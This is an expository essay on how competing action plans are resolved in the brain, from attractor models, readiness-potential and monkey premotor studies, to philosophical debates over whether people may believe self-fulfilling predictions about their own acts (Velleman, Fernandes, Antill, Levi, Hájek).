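Because inhibition (w) is stronger than the leak (k), any gap between the plans widens, here by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. If a random fluctuation puts the left plan ahead by 0.01, the right plan falls to zero about 0.4 seconds later, and the left one then climbs towards 1. With a lead of 0.1, the right plan would reach zero in about 0.2 seconds. If inhibition were weaker than the leak, the gap would shrink instead, and both plans would stay below the threshold.

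A small difference in input greatly changes each plan's chance of winning. Suppose the plans start level and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.1 over a tenth of a second. With equal inputs, each plan wins half the time. The left plan wins about 69 per cent of the time if its input is 5 per cent higher, 84 per cent if it is 10 per cent higher, and 98 per cent if it is 20 per cent higher. Reward could supply such a bias, but so could something irrelevant to the coffee. *Repetition effects* reports that when people use the same hand again, the competition starts closer to that hand's threshold.

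The equations also show why the winner is hard to dislodge. Once the left plan is at 1, the right plan gains 1 from its input and loses 2 to inhibition, so its input would have to more than double before it began to recover. At the start, a difference of a few per cent could have decided the contest.

Neuroscientists call the two winning states attractors, since nearby states move towards them. They are stable in the same sense as the outer fixed points of the woman's response function. Xiao-Jing Wang's 2002 attractor model simulates two groups of nerve cells, each of which sustains its own activity and suppresses the other through a shared set of inhibitory cells. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* applies a similar idea to something more like getting out of bed. Its model resembles a ball knocked about at random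 in a landscape with two valleys, one for inactivity and one for activity. The ridge between them is the threshold.

### One plan at a time or two?

The best-known evidence for parallel plans comes from monkeys. Cisek and Kalaska, in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005), recorded from an area that helps prepare arm movements. Many cells there have a preferred direction and fire most before a reach that way. As the review *Should I stay or should I go?* explains, the monkeys saw two possible targets in opposite directions, and after a delay a cue with no direction of its own indicated which was correct. When the two targets appeared, 43 per cent of the directional cells active in the task fired if either target was near their preferred direction. The population therefore carried two signals at once, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the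 correct reach grew stronger and the other faded.

Cisek and Kalaska had averaged each cell's activity over many trials, and an average can show two plans even if no single trial contains both. Suppose a monkey nearly always starts by planning a reach to the right, then switches if the cue indicates the left target. Cells that fire most for reaches to the right will fire early in nearly every trial, including those that end with a reach to the left, so on average they will seem to respond to both options. Cisek and Kalaska had checked for random guessing between the targets. But in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) simulated a monkey that guessed with a strong bias, and the same check wrongly indicated two simultaneous plans.

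Dekleva and colleagues then recorded from more than a hundred neurons at once in each of two monkeys, which let them read the plan on a single trial. Two opposite targets appeared for about a second and vanished, and then one came back to show which was correct. The researchers scored how closely the activity in the blank period, before the monkeys could know which target was correct, resembled plans for both reaches. When they simulated two simultaneous plans, 84 per cent of the scores for one monkey and 87 per cent for the other were above their cut-off. In the real recordings, only 6 and 3 per cent were. The figures were 3 and 1 per cent when the monkeys had seen only one target, so the two-target recordings gave very little evidence of a second plan.

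On some trials the cue never came, and the two targets were equally likely to bring a reward. These trials were close to pure picking, and the plan the monkey formed first largely predicted where it reached. The monkeys had favourite directions, but these changed between sessions, so the monkeys probably did not favour a direction because that reach was easier.

The first plan was also hard to give up. The monkeys reached for the wrong target on 16 and 27 per cent of the trials with a cue, despite having seen the right one. In over 90 per cent of these errors, they had either kept their first plan throughout or switched to the correct one and then gone back. The equations predict this resistance to reversal, but it is not absolute. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, which also followed two monkeys' free choices as they happened, found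 that the animals usually settled on a target quickly and stayed with it but sometimes seemed to change their minds.

Dekleva and colleagues allow that their monkeys may have used a simpler strategy than Cisek and Kalaska's, because their task required no memorising and involved little time pressure. Two plans might also appear only after long training. Or a brief competition could have ended before the test for two plans began. The blank period started at least three-quarters of a second after the targets appeared, and in the illustration above, a lead of 0.01 settles the contest in about half that time. An early end would be consistent with the idea that plans compete, but not with Cisek and Kalaska's claim that the two signals last until the cue.

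*Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025) provides behavioural evidence that people form plans in parallel. People took longer to start reaching when they had to choose between two targets than when there was only one, but they were better at stopping the reach if told to. The proposed explanation is that competing plans weaken each other, which leaves both further from the threshold. The same happens in the equations, where two balanced plans each sit at one third and a plan alone reaches 1. But people may have been better at stopping partly because they started later, which gave them more time to cancel the movement. They could also have started later because they formed only one plan and took a moment to decide which. The results are consistent with competition, but they can't replace recordings of single trials.

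### Noise that reaches a threshold

If the inputs are equal, noise determines the outcome in the equations. The evidence that noise can start a movement comes from experiments on when people move. Before someone moves spontaneously, the voltage over the top of the head drifts for a second or more. Researchers discovered this drift, the readiness potential, in 1965 and took it as a sign that the brain was preparing to move. In Benjamin Libet's experiments of the early 1980s, it began 300 milliseconds or more before people reported an urge to move, and many concluded that the brain decides before the person does.

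Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation. They asked 16 people to watch a dot circle a clock face and to press a button whenever they liked after its first turn, without planning when. Their model uses one half of the pair of equations above, with no rival plan:

change in x = I − kx + noise.

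The person presses when x reaches a threshold. I is a weak general urge to get on with the task. Schurger and colleagues estimated from how long people waited that I was 0.11, k was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.298. The urge alone would bring x to 0.11/0.5, or 0.22, and keep it there, below the threshold. Noise moves x around that level with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a fluctuation eventually carries it over the threshold.

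The slow build-up follows from how researchers calculate the readiness potential. They average only the stretches of recording that end in a movement, and in the model each of those ends with x rising to the threshold. Averaging the water level just before each wave that topped a sea wall would similarly produce a smooth rise. The model, with the values estimated from the waiting times, closely matched the shape of the recorded potential up to the last 150 milliseconds, when the movement is under way.

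If x is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest to a signal when x happens to be high already. A second experiment tested this by playing clicks at random moments and having people press as soon as they heard one. The fastest third of responses came after a drift like the readiness potential, which began well before the click, although nobody could have known that the click was coming.

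Schurger and colleagues suggest that noise could determine which action a person takes as well as when. Someone who is somewhat hungry and somewhat thirsty might reach for a muffin or a cup of coffee depending on a random fluctuation. They add that the readiness potential could reflect such noise, but that they have not proved it does.

Later results suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose to skip ahead while waiting for something to appear on a screen with people who skipped when told to. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before the self-initiated skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that brain activity predicted, three to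 five seconds ahead, when a mouse would pull a lever. Prediction alone does not rule out noise. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, stresses that noise in the brain drifts slowly. A slow drift can carry information about the near future. Still, the mouse results suggest that the activity is not just random.

### When the outcome matters

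Pressing a button at an arbitrary moment is very different from deciding something that matters. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared picking and choosing directly. Eighteen people who cared about social causes saw the names of two charities at a time and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, they chose which charity would get $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key they pressed. So in half the design, as with the two identical cups, neither option was better. Some pairs were easy, because the person had earlier rated one charity much higher, and others were hard.

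They also fitted a model in which two noisy accumulators race to a threshold, one for the charity the person had rated higher and one for the other.

| Decision | Average time | Agreed with earlier ratings | Fitted inputs (higher-rated, other) | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to one, easy | 2.13 s | 99% | 0.23, 0.06 | 0.08 |
| $1,000 to one, hard | 2.52 s | 83% | 0.18, 0.09 | 0.11 |
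| $500 to each, easy | 0.98 s | 54% | 0.24, 0.21 | 0.22 |
| $500 to each, hard | 1.00 s | 49% | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.23 |

When the money depended on which key the person pressed, the inputs differed by a factor of two or more and there was little noise. When it did not, the inputs were nearly equal and the noise was at least twice as large, so the noise mostly determined which key the person pressed.

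The readiness potential was clear before arbitrary presses but did not differ significantly from zero before consequential ones. That alone does not show it was absent, and though other tests favoured absence, one was inconclusive. A separate signal linked to moving one hand or the other was the same in both conditions, so the difference does not seem to come from the movement itself. Maoz and colleagues conclude that noise drives arbitrary decisions while the values of the options drive consequential ones, probably through different circuits. Even if the potential was much weaker rather than absent before consequential decisions, findings from arbitrary movements may not apply to them.

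The table also shows that hard choices took longer than easy ones when $1,000 was at stake, but that people took only about a second when nothing was at stake. If competition between plans worked the same way in every decision, near ties should always be slow, because neither plan has much of an advantage. When nothing was at stake, people seem to have first recognised that they had no reason to prefer either key, and then let noise decide. If the woman thinks it matters whether she gets up, her tie is more like a hard choice between charities than like the two cups, and she may weigh it for some time.

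The model's two accumulators race without inhibiting each other, so its success is not evidence that plans suppress each other. Maoz and colleagues do not claim that it is the only model that would fit, or the best.

### Competing movements and competing predictions

These experiments on hand movements don't show that predictions compete. In the equations, L stands for the activity of some neurons, and the mathematics is the same whatever that activity represents. Two competing reaches are competing self-predictions if active inference is right, but if the command account is right, they are competing commands, and what the brain predicts depends on which command wins. A cell that fires before every reach to the left is consistent with both accounts.

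This evidence bears less directly on conscious predictions. Participants in Schurger and colleagues' experiment reported feeling the urge to press about 152 milliseconds before pressing, which the researchers propose is roughly when the activity crosses the threshold. If so, the thought "I'm about to press" came too late to influence that crossing. But Maoz and colleagues consider such clock reports highly problematic and did not use them. Schurger and colleagues also told participants not to decide in advance when to press, which excluded the case of most interest here. Their experiment therefore can't measure the effect of a prediction like that of the woman at the counter, who can say "left" to herself and then take the left cup.

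Some decisions also come before any particular movement. *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity* gives the example of someone who chooses boots online before going to the shop to buy them. It found that monkeys' premotor cortex showed activity related to a decision only when the animals already knew which movement went with which answer. The woman can likewise decide at midnight that she will get up at six, when her brain has no reason to prepare to move her legs out of bed. Her plans for the morning may compete in much the same way elsewhere in the brain, but recordings of prepared reaches can't show whether they do.

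## Is it rational to believe whichever self-fulfilling prediction one prefers?

A brain may settle on one of two self-predictions because the predicted action is expected to bring more reward, or because noise put that prediction ahead. Neither is evidence that the prediction is true. Expecting a dry afternoon because one wants a picnic is wishful thinking, and the woman in bed may seem to be doing the same if she expects to get up because she would like to. Velleman thinks the cases differ because people are entitled to believe what they want to believe about their next action, and do so whenever they form an intention.

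### Velleman's argument

The argument starts from Velleman's claim, as Fernandes explains it, that every agent has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. This desire gives her an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do.

1. The woman is somewhat motivated to get up and somewhat motivated to stay. Because she also wants to act as she expects, either expectation would tip the balance and make itself true.
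2. She knows this about herself. As soon as she expects to get up, she will have good evidence that she will, namely that she expects it and that the expectation is self-fulfilling. The same goes for staying.
3. Rules about evidence exist to help people reach true beliefs. A rule against forming a belief that would be true once formed, and that the evidence would then support, would not serve that purpose.
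4. So before she has formed either belief, she may form whichever she likes.
5. She forms the one she wants to be true, and that belief is her intention.

The first step depends on how strongly she wants to act as she expects. Suppose her motives for staying in bed have a strength of 6, her motives for getting up have a strength of 5, and this desire adds 2 to whichever she expects to do. If she expects to get up, she will, because the motives for getting up now total 7 against 6. If she expects to stay, she will stay, by 8 to 5. But if the desire adds only 0.5, she will stay in bed whatever she expects. Velleman needs the desire to be stronger than the difference between her other motives. The voting experiments give little sign of a desire that strong, though they tested expectations about the next day or later.

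The argument also has the awkward consequence that people can't decide to do what they are very strongly motivated to do. If the bedroom is on fire and her motives for leaving have a strength of 20, far more than her motives for staying, the belief that she will stay would be false, so her only self-fulfilling belief is that she will leave. Fernandes notes this consequence and says that Velleman accepts it.

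### Predicting against the evidence

Velleman permits even predictions that the evidence contradicts. He illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient and the nurse then takes the patient there. Suppose the patient needs an operation and there is a 99 per cent chance that the doctor will say "the operating theatre". On the total evidence, the chance that the patient will go to the X-ray room is then at most one per cent, and the doctor knows this. But he also knows that if he predicts the X-ray room, the patient will go there, so he can make a prediction that is almost certainly false on his total evidence and still be correct.

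The two probabilities are consistent. The chance that the patient will go to the X-ray room is 1 per cent when we allow for everything the doctor might say, and nearly 100 per cent given that he says "the X-ray room". The evidence favours the theatre only because it includes evidence about what he will say. Velleman concludes that even if the total evidence guaranteed one destination, the doctor would be correct in predicting others, "within reason", meaning places he could actually send the patient. This is why Velleman thinks the woman may expect to get up despite her record of staying in bed.

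The doctor's words are also an instruction, which makes the example less clear than it looks. One could say that he decides where the patient should go and then predicts that the nurse will obey. His decision would then be part of his evidence, and his belief would not go against the evidence. Velleman can't describe the woman this way, since on his theory she makes no decision apart from the belief.

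James Joyce and Jenann Ismael, who hold that believing one decides is deciding, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to a desire for self-knowledge. Joyce says that an agent's evidence never constrains her belief about what she decides, and Ismael says that the evidence is irrelevant because the agent can't be wrong. Both require her to form the belief while deliberating about what to do, and Joyce also requires her to believe that the decision will cause the action.

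If deciding is believing that one decides, as their version holds, the belief seems to be only about itself. Fernandes suggests that the belief could get its content from its tendency to cause a particular action, which would stop the regress. To know that her feet will reach the floor, the person deciding would still need ordinary evidence that her decisions usually work.

### Evidence that comes too late

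Fernandes objects to the move from the second step to the fourth. What a person may believe now depends on the evidence she has now, not on the evidence she would have if she believed something else. Once the woman expects to get up, she has evidence that she will. Before that, she does not have both evidence that she will get up and evidence that she will stay. Fernandes credits this objection to Paul Grice (1971), Rae Langton (2004) and Kieran Setiya (2008).

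Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate Langton's worries with a thought experiment. A box contains a square of card that is whatever colour you believe it is. It's hard to see how you could form a belief about its colour, since nothing about the box suggests red rather than green. Even if you could, it's unclear whether you would be right to, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, and here the card's colour would depend on your belief.

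Fernandes adapts another of Langton's cases. Carlo has noticed that he always gets the Christmas present he expects. He thinks Santa is responsible, but his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If Carlo expects a toy bear just because he'd like one, his expectation will come true, but he doesn't seem justified in forming it. Fernandes thinks the same holds after Carlo learns what his mother has been doing.

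Velleman replies, in a passage Antill quotes, that someone who forms a self-fulfilling belief is "running toward" the evidence rather than ahead of it. The evidence consists in the belief itself, so she can't have it first, but she knows she will have it once she forms the belief. This reply has some force in Carlo's case. Once he knows how his mother chooses presents, expecting a bear is very like ordering one, and he seems no more foolish to announce "I'm getting a bear this year" than a diner who tells the waiter he will have the salad. But nobody needs evidence to place an order, so Velleman still has to show that something so much like an order is also a belief.

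Fernandes's second objection is that beliefs people take on trust can also have epistemic freedom, so this freedom can't explain why decisions in particular feel free. Suppose Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed. Her partner says she will, and she believes him. Because she tends to do what she expects to do, she goes to bed. If he had said she would have a bath, she would have believed that and had one instead. Both beliefs would be self-fulfilling, and she may know this. She therefore has epistemic freedom on Velleman's definition, even though she is simply taking her partner's word.

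Velleman could add that a belief is a decision only if it arises from a desire. Fernandes answers that the desire would then explain the feeling of freedom, since wanting something to be true does nothing to justify believing it. This weakens Velleman's explanation of that feeling, but it doesn't show that the woman would be unreasonable to believe what she likes.

### Believing at will

Most philosophers think that nobody can believe something just by choosing to. If a stranger offers you a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining, and you can see a clear sky, the money gives you a good reason to want the belief but doesn't help you acquire it. Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is impossible in principle, because to believe something is to take it to be true. If a person knew she had acquired a belief without regard to its truth, she couldn't go on taking it to be true,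 so it wouldn't be a belief.

Barbara Winters noticed a gap in this argument. The argument rules out beliefs that a person's will sustains, but not beliefs that begin that way and are then sustained by something else. Velleman uses this gap to argue that the woman can start to believe that she will get up because she wants to, and continue to believe it because she now has evidence that it is true. The bribed belief about rain would have no such evidence to sustain it.

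This reply removes one reason for thinking that people can't form self-predictions at will. Fernandes argues that Velleman's account needs more than that, because a person can know that a belief would be true if she formed it and also know that she can't form it. In her example, Raamy is so stubborn about acting on his expectations that he would swim in a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was about to. But he is too frightened of crocodiles even to imagine doing so. He has epistemic freedom by Velleman's definition, because the belief would come true if he formed it, yet he doesn't feel free to swim.

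In another of her examples, a teacher asks Yun to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix. Yun is good at arithmetic but doesn't know what an eigenvalue is. If she believed she would compute them, she would have to have the concept, and because she is diligent, she would then do the calculation. But she can't form a belief about something she has no concept of.

To exclude such cases, Velleman must add that the person seems able to form each belief. Fernandes thinks this makes the rest of the theory redundant. If people seem able to form either of two beliefs, and those beliefs are decisions, then they already seem able to decide either way, whether or not the beliefs would be justified. She thinks it is more promising to explain the feeling of freedom by the fact that people don't know what they will decide, and she draws partly on Isaac Levi's work on whether agents can assign probabilities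 to their own acts.

Byrnes's model may explain this ability. In the model, the thought "I am getting up now" grows stronger because it has positive valence, and the action follows. If that thought counts as a belief, the brain has formed it because the person wanted it, and they did not first have to choose what to believe. Such a process would explain how the fifth step in Velleman's argument could happen. It would not show that the fourth step is correct, because a brain could work this way whether or not people were entitled to the resulting beliefs.

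### Intending what one doubts

People also seem to intend things without believing that they will do them. Suppose the woman intends to run a marathon. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running, so her chance of running it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. She would be overconfident if she simply believed that she would run it, but she can still intend to.

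Velleman has an answer, because he distinguishes what a person has decided on from the goal she acts for. The woman has decided to train and apply for a place, and she believes she will do both. The marathon is her goal. This distinction fits one ordinary use of "decide", but it makes what she intends depend on how reliable she is. If she often skips training, she can't have decided to train either, and may have decided only to put on her running shoes.

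Joyce and Ismael avoid the problem because someone can be certain that she is deciding to enter a marathon while doubting that she will run it. Another possibility, discussed in the MIT notes, is that an intention must come with a belief but is not itself that belief. The marathon example counts against this view too if the belief has to be that she will succeed. It doesn't count against the weaker requirement that she not believe she will fail. But someone who merely doesn't expect to fail has no self-fulfilling belief, so Velleman can't base his account on the weaker requirement.

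### Having a true belief and knowing what is true

Antill finds an ambiguity in Velleman's third step. A person who wants to reach the truth may want to acquire a true belief, or she may want to believe whatever is in fact true. For a belief about rain, these aims coincide, because the way to make sure her belief is true is to find out whether it is raining.

In bed, she can achieve the first aim without the second. She can establish that whatever she believes about getting up will be true, and still have no idea whether she will. Antill draws this distinction between knowing that any answer would be correct and having an answer.

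He thinks belief has the second aim, and that this rules out Velleman's permission. If reasons are good enough to show that she will get up, they must also be good enough to show that she won't stay in bed, since the two predictions can't both be true. The fact that her beliefs are self-fulfilling supports both predictions equally, so it can't show that either is true, and on its own it doesn't permit her to believe either. Practical reasons, by contrast, can permit either of two incompatible actions, because both actions can be good. If lemonade and iced tea are equally good for quenching thirst, a thirsty person has enough reason to drink either.

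Antill thinks a belief differs from a guess because it comes from working out how things are. A defender of Velleman might say that believing is an activity whose goal is to be right, but that describes guessing, and a quiz contestant can guess either of two answers. In *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), Antill adds that Velleman himself, in later work with Nishi Shah, described the aim of belief as believing something only if it is true. That description is much closer to Antill's reading than to the one Velleman's argument requires.

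Antill also argues that preference couldn't settle the matter even if both beliefs were permissible. Suppose morality allows someone to volunteer either at the Red Cross or at a soup kitchen. She can choose the Red Cross because she would rather learn first aid than cook. But she can't choose a hospital because she loves Sophocles, since that isn't relevant to where she volunteers. Similarly, the pleasures of an early morning are relevant to whether to get up, but not to whether it is true that she will.

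If Antill is right, it's unclear what the woman should think instead. Disbelief has the same defect as belief, and Antill doesn't think that her evidence supports suspending judgment either. He concludes that the evidence doesn't pick out any attitude. A rule that forbids every answer is hard to follow, especially for someone who will stay in bed if she hesitates. Velleman can fairly say that his rule at least leaves her with a true belief.

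### Can the same evidence permit two beliefs?

Velleman's view conflicts with the uniqueness thesis, which says that a body of evidence supports at most one attitude to a proposition. If two jurors with exactly the same evidence disagree about a defendant's guilt, the thesis implies that at least one of them is not being perfectly rational. Permissivists reject the thesis, but many make only modest claims, such as that two people can reasonably weigh the same evidence by different standards. *Epistemic freedom revisited* stresses that Velleman goes much further by allowing one person, with one standard and in one situation, either to believe or to disbelieve a proposition.

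Around 2015, philosophers began to use self-fulfilling beliefs as counterexamples to uniqueness, as in Kopec's *A Counterexample to the Uniqueness Thesis* (2015). Thomas Raleigh's *Another Argument Against Uniqueness* (2015) argues from what it calls "Safespot" propositions, which are certain to be true if one takes a particular attitude to them. "I am about to get up" is an example, if believing it is enough to get the woman out of bed. Raleigh relies on a principle close to Velleman's, that someone may rationally form a belief if she knows that it would be true. "I am about to stay in bed" meets the same condition, so her evidence permits two incompatible beliefs.

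*Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* (Ross 2021) examines five proposed counterexamples and concludes that four fail and that a slight change to the thesis would accommodate the fifth. Some defenders of uniqueness have proposed a larger restriction. They hold that epistemic rationality is about tracking facts that don't depend on the mind, so it doesn't govern self-fulfilling beliefs, and such beliefs can't be counterexamples. This restriction seems too broad, because people have evidence about mind-dependent facts such as their own headaches and moods. It would have to exclude only facts that depend on the belief in question.

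Others say that the woman should suspend judgment. *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* replies that this undermines a main motive for uniqueness. People find uniqueness attractive partly because they think rational belief should be connected with truth, but someone who suspends judgment here gives up a true belief she could have had.

The woman's case also may not contradict the thesis as Ross states it, which is about people who have the same total evidence. Two women might be exactly alike until one comes to expect that she will get up and the other that she will stay. From then on their evidence differs, because each can take her own expectation into account, and each expectation may be the only rational one given that woman's evidence. The case is a counterexample only if we apply the thesis to the moment before either woman had formed a belief, and both were rational in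 forming the beliefs they did. Fernandes denies that both were rational in forming them, so the debate about uniqueness won't settle her dispute with Velleman.

### A false belief that improves the average

Some philosophers treat accuracy as the fundamental good for beliefs, and justify other rules by showing that people who break them can expect to be less accurate. A case that Hilary Greaves published in 2013 shows how judging beliefs by the accuracy they bring about can go wrong, so this approach supports Velleman less than it seems to.

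Emily can see a child playing on the grass in a garden. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her confidence that there is a child on the grass is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily knows this, so she can give the correct probability for each of the ten. The table shows the sum of her expected squared errors for all eleven children.

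| Confidence that the child is on the grass | Chance that each other child comes out | Error about the child she sees | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Emily gets the lowest total error by being certain that there is no child on the grass, though she is looking at one. This false belief adds an error of 1, but it makes the ten children in the summerhouse perfectly predictable. If there were only three children in the summerhouse, she would do better to believe what she sees, because her total error would then be 0.75. But the number of children in a summerhouse surely has no bearing on whether Emily should believe her eyes.

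Velleman and Raleigh don't have to accept this result. Their principle permits a belief only if that belief would itself be true, and "there is no child on the grass" would be false. *Epistemic freedom revisited* notes that Selim Berker makes the similar point that a requirement about individual propositions avoids some of the counterexamples to accuracy-based views. But it then asks what justifies the restriction. If rules are meant to help us acquire true beliefs, it's unclear why they should forbid one false belief that brings ten accurate ones. According to Antill, Raleigh is willing to defend permissivism by accepting that we should judge beliefs by their consequences for accuracy.

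Other defenders of accuracy say that Emily's mistake is to treat her beliefs as a way of changing the world. They think we should hold the facts fixed and ask which beliefs fit them best. Emily should be certain that the child is on the grass, because it is, and the other children then have an even chance of coming out. This approach gives the sensible answer for Emily, but it doesn't help the woman in bed, because her belief settles the facts she would have to hold fixed.

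### Reasons for the outcome

Antill rejects Velleman's argument but thinks that people may let the value of an outcome decide what they believe about it. He distinguishes pragmatic reasons, which show that having a belief would be good, from optimistic reasons, which show that the believed outcome would be good. If a mind-reading flatmate pays the woman £100 for expecting to stay in bed, the money is a pragmatic reason for that expectation, but it doesn't make staying there any better. An unhurried breakfast is an optimistic reason to expect to get up.

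Antill thinks that pragmatic reasons never justify a belief, but that optimistic reasons can when the believer controls what she is thinking about, because she then works out what will be true by deciding what is to be true. He argues that people should believe whichever self-fulfilling prediction would be best if true, and that failing to do so is an epistemic mistake as well as a practical one. This is stricter than Velleman's permission, because if getting up would be better, a woman should not expect to stay even if she prefers to. Antill's view also doesn't settle which prediction to believe when two outcomes are equally good, as with the two cups of coffee.

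A person's preferences can differ from her judgment of what would be best. Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision*, a draft dated April 2026, discusses an example of Stephen White's. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he does it now, when it will make him popular. White objects that Pierre uses his own expected disloyalty to gain something that a loyal friend would have to give up. The woman would reason in much the same way if she expected to stay in bed because she'd like to, and then used that expectation to excuse missing a meeting.

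Hieronymi doesn't think that a preference for an outcome is a reason to predict it. She distinguishes prediction from decision by the questions they answer. A tennis player may expect to lose because her opponent is better, or decide to lose because she has something to gain by it. Either way, she comes to think that she will lose. But evidence about her opponent bears on whether she will lose, while the benefits of losing bear on whether to lose. On this view, the thought of breakfast helps the woman decide to get up, and deciding leads her to expect that she will. Hieronymi suggests that people are entitled to rely on their own agency in this way until something shows them to be wrong. It is unclear whether staying in bed nine mornings out of ten would show that.

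Hieronymi also argues that a person can be certain of what she will do and still decide to do it. In her example, a woman's best friend is sure that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and expects to adopt, but she hasn't yet made this momentous decision, because she doesn't yet see the reasons in the way her friend predicts she will. She can stay confident in the prediction while she works toward the decision. The example is also a problem for theories that treat decisions as beliefs, because she already believes that she will adopt and still has to decide.

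Joyce and Ismael could reply that believing "I will decide to adopt" is not the same as believing "I hereby decide to". Velleman could reply that her belief came from a friend's word and not from her own desire. Either way, they would concede that a confident and correct belief about one's own future action may not yet be a decision. If a decision also requires her to settle the question by weighing the reasons for and against adopting, then she decides for ordinary practical reasons and doesn't need special permission to believe what she likes.

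## Should a mind treat its plans as predictions at all?

If people decide by weighing reasons, they may not need to predict their own acts while deciding. The woman in bed could compare an unhurried breakfast with another hour of warmth without asking how likely she is to get up. Some philosophers go further and say she shouldn't assign a probability to getting up until she has decided. If they are right, she doesn't have to choose between her two self-predictions, because she shouldn't be making either yet.

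### Betting on one's own act

Isaac Levi defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn shares it. They hold that while the woman is choosing, she should assign no probability to getting up or to staying, not even one half. Her flatmate may assign a probability to what she will do, and so may she when she is not choosing.

Their best-known argument is about bets. Philosophers often measure how strongly someone believes something by the bets she would accept. If she would pay at most 70p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and so is her probability.

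In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's reason for thinking that this test fails for one's own acts. Suppose the woman would rather stay in bed, but would get up for anything over £4. She should accept a bet on getting up that costs £10 and pays £15, because she can then get up and make £5. She should refuse one that costs £4 and pays £6, because £2 isn't worth getting up for, even though the price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. She should also pay £95 for a bet that pays £100, but refuse to pay £1 for one that pays £4. If these were bets on rain, she would seem to think that rain was both almost certain and unlikely. We can learn from her choices how much she dislikes getting up, but not how likely she thinks she is to do it.

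Levi's version starts with a woman who prefers to get up. Someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she does. At any price below £10, she gains by taking the bet and getting up, and at exactly £10 she loses nothing. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will get up. But Levi holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain she won't do it. The rules of rational choice are meant for rejecting options, and if staying in bed is no longer an option, there is nothing left to reject. He concludes that she should not have a probability for either act, because it would be useless to her while she decides, though he doesn't claim it would be contradictory.

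Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't make someone willing to do either alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, if the woman might stay in bed and lose her bet, she shouldn't pay £10 for it, because the most she can get back is her £10. Levi replies that if both acts are under her control, she has no room for such doubts, and if she does have them, she is predicting and not choosing. This reply is reasonable for a choice between two cups of coffee, but less convincing for people who often decide to get up and then don't.

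Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the idea that probabilities are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, likewise conclude that we can't read off a person's degree of belief from her betting rate, because a bet can interfere with what it is about. This seems a good answer to the betting argument, since a person can have a degree of belief even if a bet would measure it badly, just as a liquid has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and gives a bad reading.

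### What a probability for one's own act could do

Spohn also argued that such probabilities have no use in making decisions. Suppose breakfast is worth 10 to the woman, and she has a 0.9 chance of getting it if she gets up and a 0.1 chance if she doesn't. Getting up is then worth 9 and not getting up is worth 1. The calculation doesn't include the probability that she will get up.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes James Joyce, who accepts this point but thinks it makes the probabilities harmless. He agrees that nobody should reason "I will probably stay, so I should stay". White uses the same example of getting out of bed to show that the opposite inference is no better. If the thought that she will probably stay persuades the person in bed to get up, she will probably not stay, and she has lost her reason for getting up.

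Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, argues that these beliefs help to cause an act, because a person can't reach a deliberate decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. They don't help to justify the act. On this view, the woman's expectation could affect whether she gets up without being relevant to whether she should.

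However, this separation does not hold if a person cares about matching or defying her own expectations. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, who does the opposite of whatever someone predicts he will do. If Bob enjoys this, his expectations about his own actions affect how much he will enjoy each act, so he may reasonably take those expectations into account. The same is true of Velleman's agents, who like to do what they expect to do.

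Hájek adds that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts would also rule out probabilities for some other events. Suppose the woman believes that her flatmate will wake up if and only if she gets up and boils the kettle. A probability for his waking up would fix the probability of her doing this, so the ban would rule out both. The ban also seems wrong when options are tied. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between two equally good cups of coffee, she should assign a probability of one half to choosing each.

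Hájek also describes a theory by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that gives these act probabilities a use. In this theory, deliberating consists largely of revising them. An undecided person works out what her current mixture of inclinations is worth, then raises the probability of any option that is worth more. Suppose getting up is worth 0.8, staying is worth 0.5, and the woman starts with a probability of one half for each. Her mixture is worth 0.65, so she raises the probability of getting up, and keeps raising it until it is almost 1. But if both options are worth 0.5, neither is better than the mixture, so her probability stays wherever it started and the theory does not break the tie.

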